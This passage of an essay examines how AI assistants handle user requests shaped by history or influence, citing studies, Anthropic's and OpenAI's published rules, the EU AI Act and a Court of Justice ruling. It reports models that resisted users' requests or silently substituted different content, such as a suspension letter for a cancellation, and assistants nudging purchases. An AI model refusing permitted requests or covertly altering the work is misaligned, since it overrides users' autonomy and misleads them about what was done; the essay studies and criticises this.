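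The reports can't show how common this is, because the search looked specifically for such complaints. A second study reproduced the conflict in six models under controlled conditions. The models largely kept their earlier view of the user. Some openly resisted the new request, while others did the work but changed its content.

In the third study, 360 people dealt with an assistant that had been instructed to cancel something. When the assistant objected openly, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent matched their request. When it wrote a letter of suspension instead of cancellation, people sent letters about as often as usual, and 75% sent the suspension letter. Eleven of them still said at the end that they wanted to cancel. Others who sent it may have come to prefer suspension, in which case the substituted letter had shaped what they wanted.

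Substitution is therefore worse than refusal, although it looks more helpful. If the assistant decided that Dana never sticks with anything and bought her one month instead of a year, she might not notice until the app stopped working. If it declined, she could at least buy the year herself.

*When History Overrides Intent* makes an exception for people who have authorised the assistant to keep an earlier rule. Alice did this when she asked her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food, and Dana would do it by banning purchases after midnight. An assistant that infers a rule from someone's past behaviour has no such permission. It can mention the pattern, but then it should do what the person now asks.

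### What the companies' rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules that bear on how requests are shaped and on when an AI should obey them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists what Claude should attend to when it helps someone, including their immediate desires, deeper goals, autonomy and wellbeing. Autonomy covers decisions within a person's own life. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should then try to fix it that way. Wellbeing means giving weight to a person's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. These instructions are about obeying requests, and they favour buying Dana's app after at most a comment.

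The constitution also limits how Claude may influence people. Claude may change their minds with evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Askell and colleagues consider it a warning sign if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling the person how it was influencing them. A model could check for this without settling the definition of manipulation. The 2 a.m. offer would fail that check, and an honest argument for the yearly plan would pass. They also apply something like the endorsement view to habits, accepting reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection.

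Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, but concede that judgment is harder to predict and evaluate. They think firm rules make most sense where mistakes would be very serious, where a model's judgment may be unreliable, or where people would have an incentive to manipulate a model that lacked a firm commitment. A sale from which the provider profits seems a good candidate for a firm rule, because the provider trained the judgment the model would otherwise rely on.

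OpenAI's current Model Spec addresses requests that people might later regret. Mowshowitz quotes a passage about a user who wants to send an angry email. The model should consider how the user might respond to more information or time to think, and can raise those points. But it must not act as though the user had already reached the conclusion it predicts. If the model predicts the user might not endorse the request on reflection, it should check with the user.

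This rule about obeying stops an assistant from replacing Dana's request with a guess about what a wiser Dana would want. It supports asking her a question but offers little support for refusing. The new guidance on memory is similar. According to Mowshowitz, models should use what they know of a person's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request, which would rule out the suspension letter. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases.

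Mowshowitz reports that the new version keeps the commitment against manipulation, under which OpenAI also rules out uses that undermine human autonomy. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. In March 2026, it reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…" in one of its models. These teasers resemble the promise of one more thing that kept people talking to Jessie, and reducing them required no judgment about any user's state of mind.

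Under an older rule, models should prefer actions that people can reverse. Nobody could override this rule before, but a user now can. This change makes little difference to Dana, who hasn't asked for a purchase she can't undo, but a persuasive assistant could talk someone into waiving the protection.

These rules describe the companies' aims. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude won't always live up to the constitution, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Either company can change its rules at any time.

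### What European law says

Companies can't rewrite the European Union's AI Act, whose bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system from the market, and from use, if all of the following are true:

1. It uses techniques that work below people's awareness, or that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
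3. People therefore make a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition resembles the no-AI baseline. Because the second includes the word "effect", a ban doesn't always require proof that anyone planned to distort behaviour. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 add that a system can pick up manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. Dana's case would probably fail on the fourth condition, since paying for a year of a meditation app doesn't significantly harm an adult who can afford it.

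Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Dana's loneliness wouldn't qualify, because the guidelines name loneliness as something anyone may experience, not a specific situation of this kind. Under the guidelines, exploiting it could still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

Both bans restrict how those who supply or use the system may shape a request, but they don't cover whether anyone should carry out that request. If a company broke Article 5, its customer's order could still stand unless another law let the customer cancel it.

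The EU's Court of Justice considered framing in Compass Banca, decided in November 2024 under the law on unfair commercial practices. An Italian lender had offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance. Italy's competition authority considered this aggressive and wanted the lender to leave some time between the two signatures. The Court accepted that the average consumer, defined in EU law as reasonably well informed and careful, can still have biases that impair a decision. But it held that offering the two products together isn't unfair in all circumstances, so an authority has to show that the particular seller acted unfairly. If the authority shows this, it can require a reasonable pause between the signatures, unless a less restrictive remedy would work.

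The judgment also concerns how a request is shaped, but the remedy affects how it is carried out too, because the lender can't complete the sale on the spot even for a customer who is ready to sign. The remedy is therefore the closest legal parallel to waiting until noon before buying Dana's app. The pause applies to everyone who buys from that seller in that way, so nobody has to work out which customers the framing influenced. On this reasoning, framing is sometimes unfair and sometimes not, so a price shown to Dana only as a saving would need the same inquiry into the seller's conduct.

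The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which would deal with manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation, again mostly forms of shaping. The Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the Act doesn't yet bind anyone. It might still matter more to Dana than the AI Act does, because consumer law doesn't usually require significant harm, and streak reminders are an obvious example of a design it could cover.

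### A rule for the assistant's own influence

This suggests a narrower rule, under which an assistant examines how a request arose only when the assistant itself, its provider or an advertiser paying the provider helped produce it. The assistant has a record of its own messages, and the provider knows its own campaigns and commissions. Neither has to ask Dana about her friends or her childhood. The provider also bears much of the cost of a needless delay, in lost sales, and can avoid it by not making offers at 2 a.m.

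The narrower rule also gives the provider less power, since a provider that can question only the requests its own system encouraged has no excuse to block purchases inspired by a rival's advertising. It also directly addresses the worry that a request-anchored assistant could authorise its own actions.

One objection to a rule about the assistant's own influence is that most influence on requests comes from elsewhere. Advertising, social media, friends and habit shaped what people wanted long before they had assistants. The rule would cover Dana, who risks the price of an app, but not a woman who may lose her savings to a man who feigns love online. Companies could also adapt to the rule. If one company's companion app persuades Dana at night and another company's assistant takes her order in the morning, neither has both shaped the request and obeyed it. This may become common without anyone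 planning it as people come to use several AI systems.

Slow influence is also hard to detect, because six months of ordinary suggestions may change what Dana wants without any single message in the record looking wrong. A provider could look for such effects by comparing groups of customers, as it could with framing, but that wouldn't show whether Dana herself had been influenced.

The objection is right about how much the rule leaves out, but a broader rule would have to detect the rest. Suppose the assistant had produced only 10 of the 100 wrongly shaped requests in the earlier example. If its record shows that 30 requests, including those 10, followed its own doubtful offers, it can ask 30 people one question each. Twenty of those questions will be needless, or two for every useful one. The general detector catches far more of the wrongly shaped requests, but it raises about six false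 alarms for each one, and that assumes an accuracy that no detector of manipulation has yet shown.

For a meditation app, missing the other 90 is probably the less harmful error, because most of those people can get a refund or will lose little. That isn't true when someone is about to send her savings to a stranger. In that case the assistant should also act on outside influence that it can plainly see, as a solicitor would, because even a flag that is usually wrong can justify an hour's delay and a phone call to the bank.
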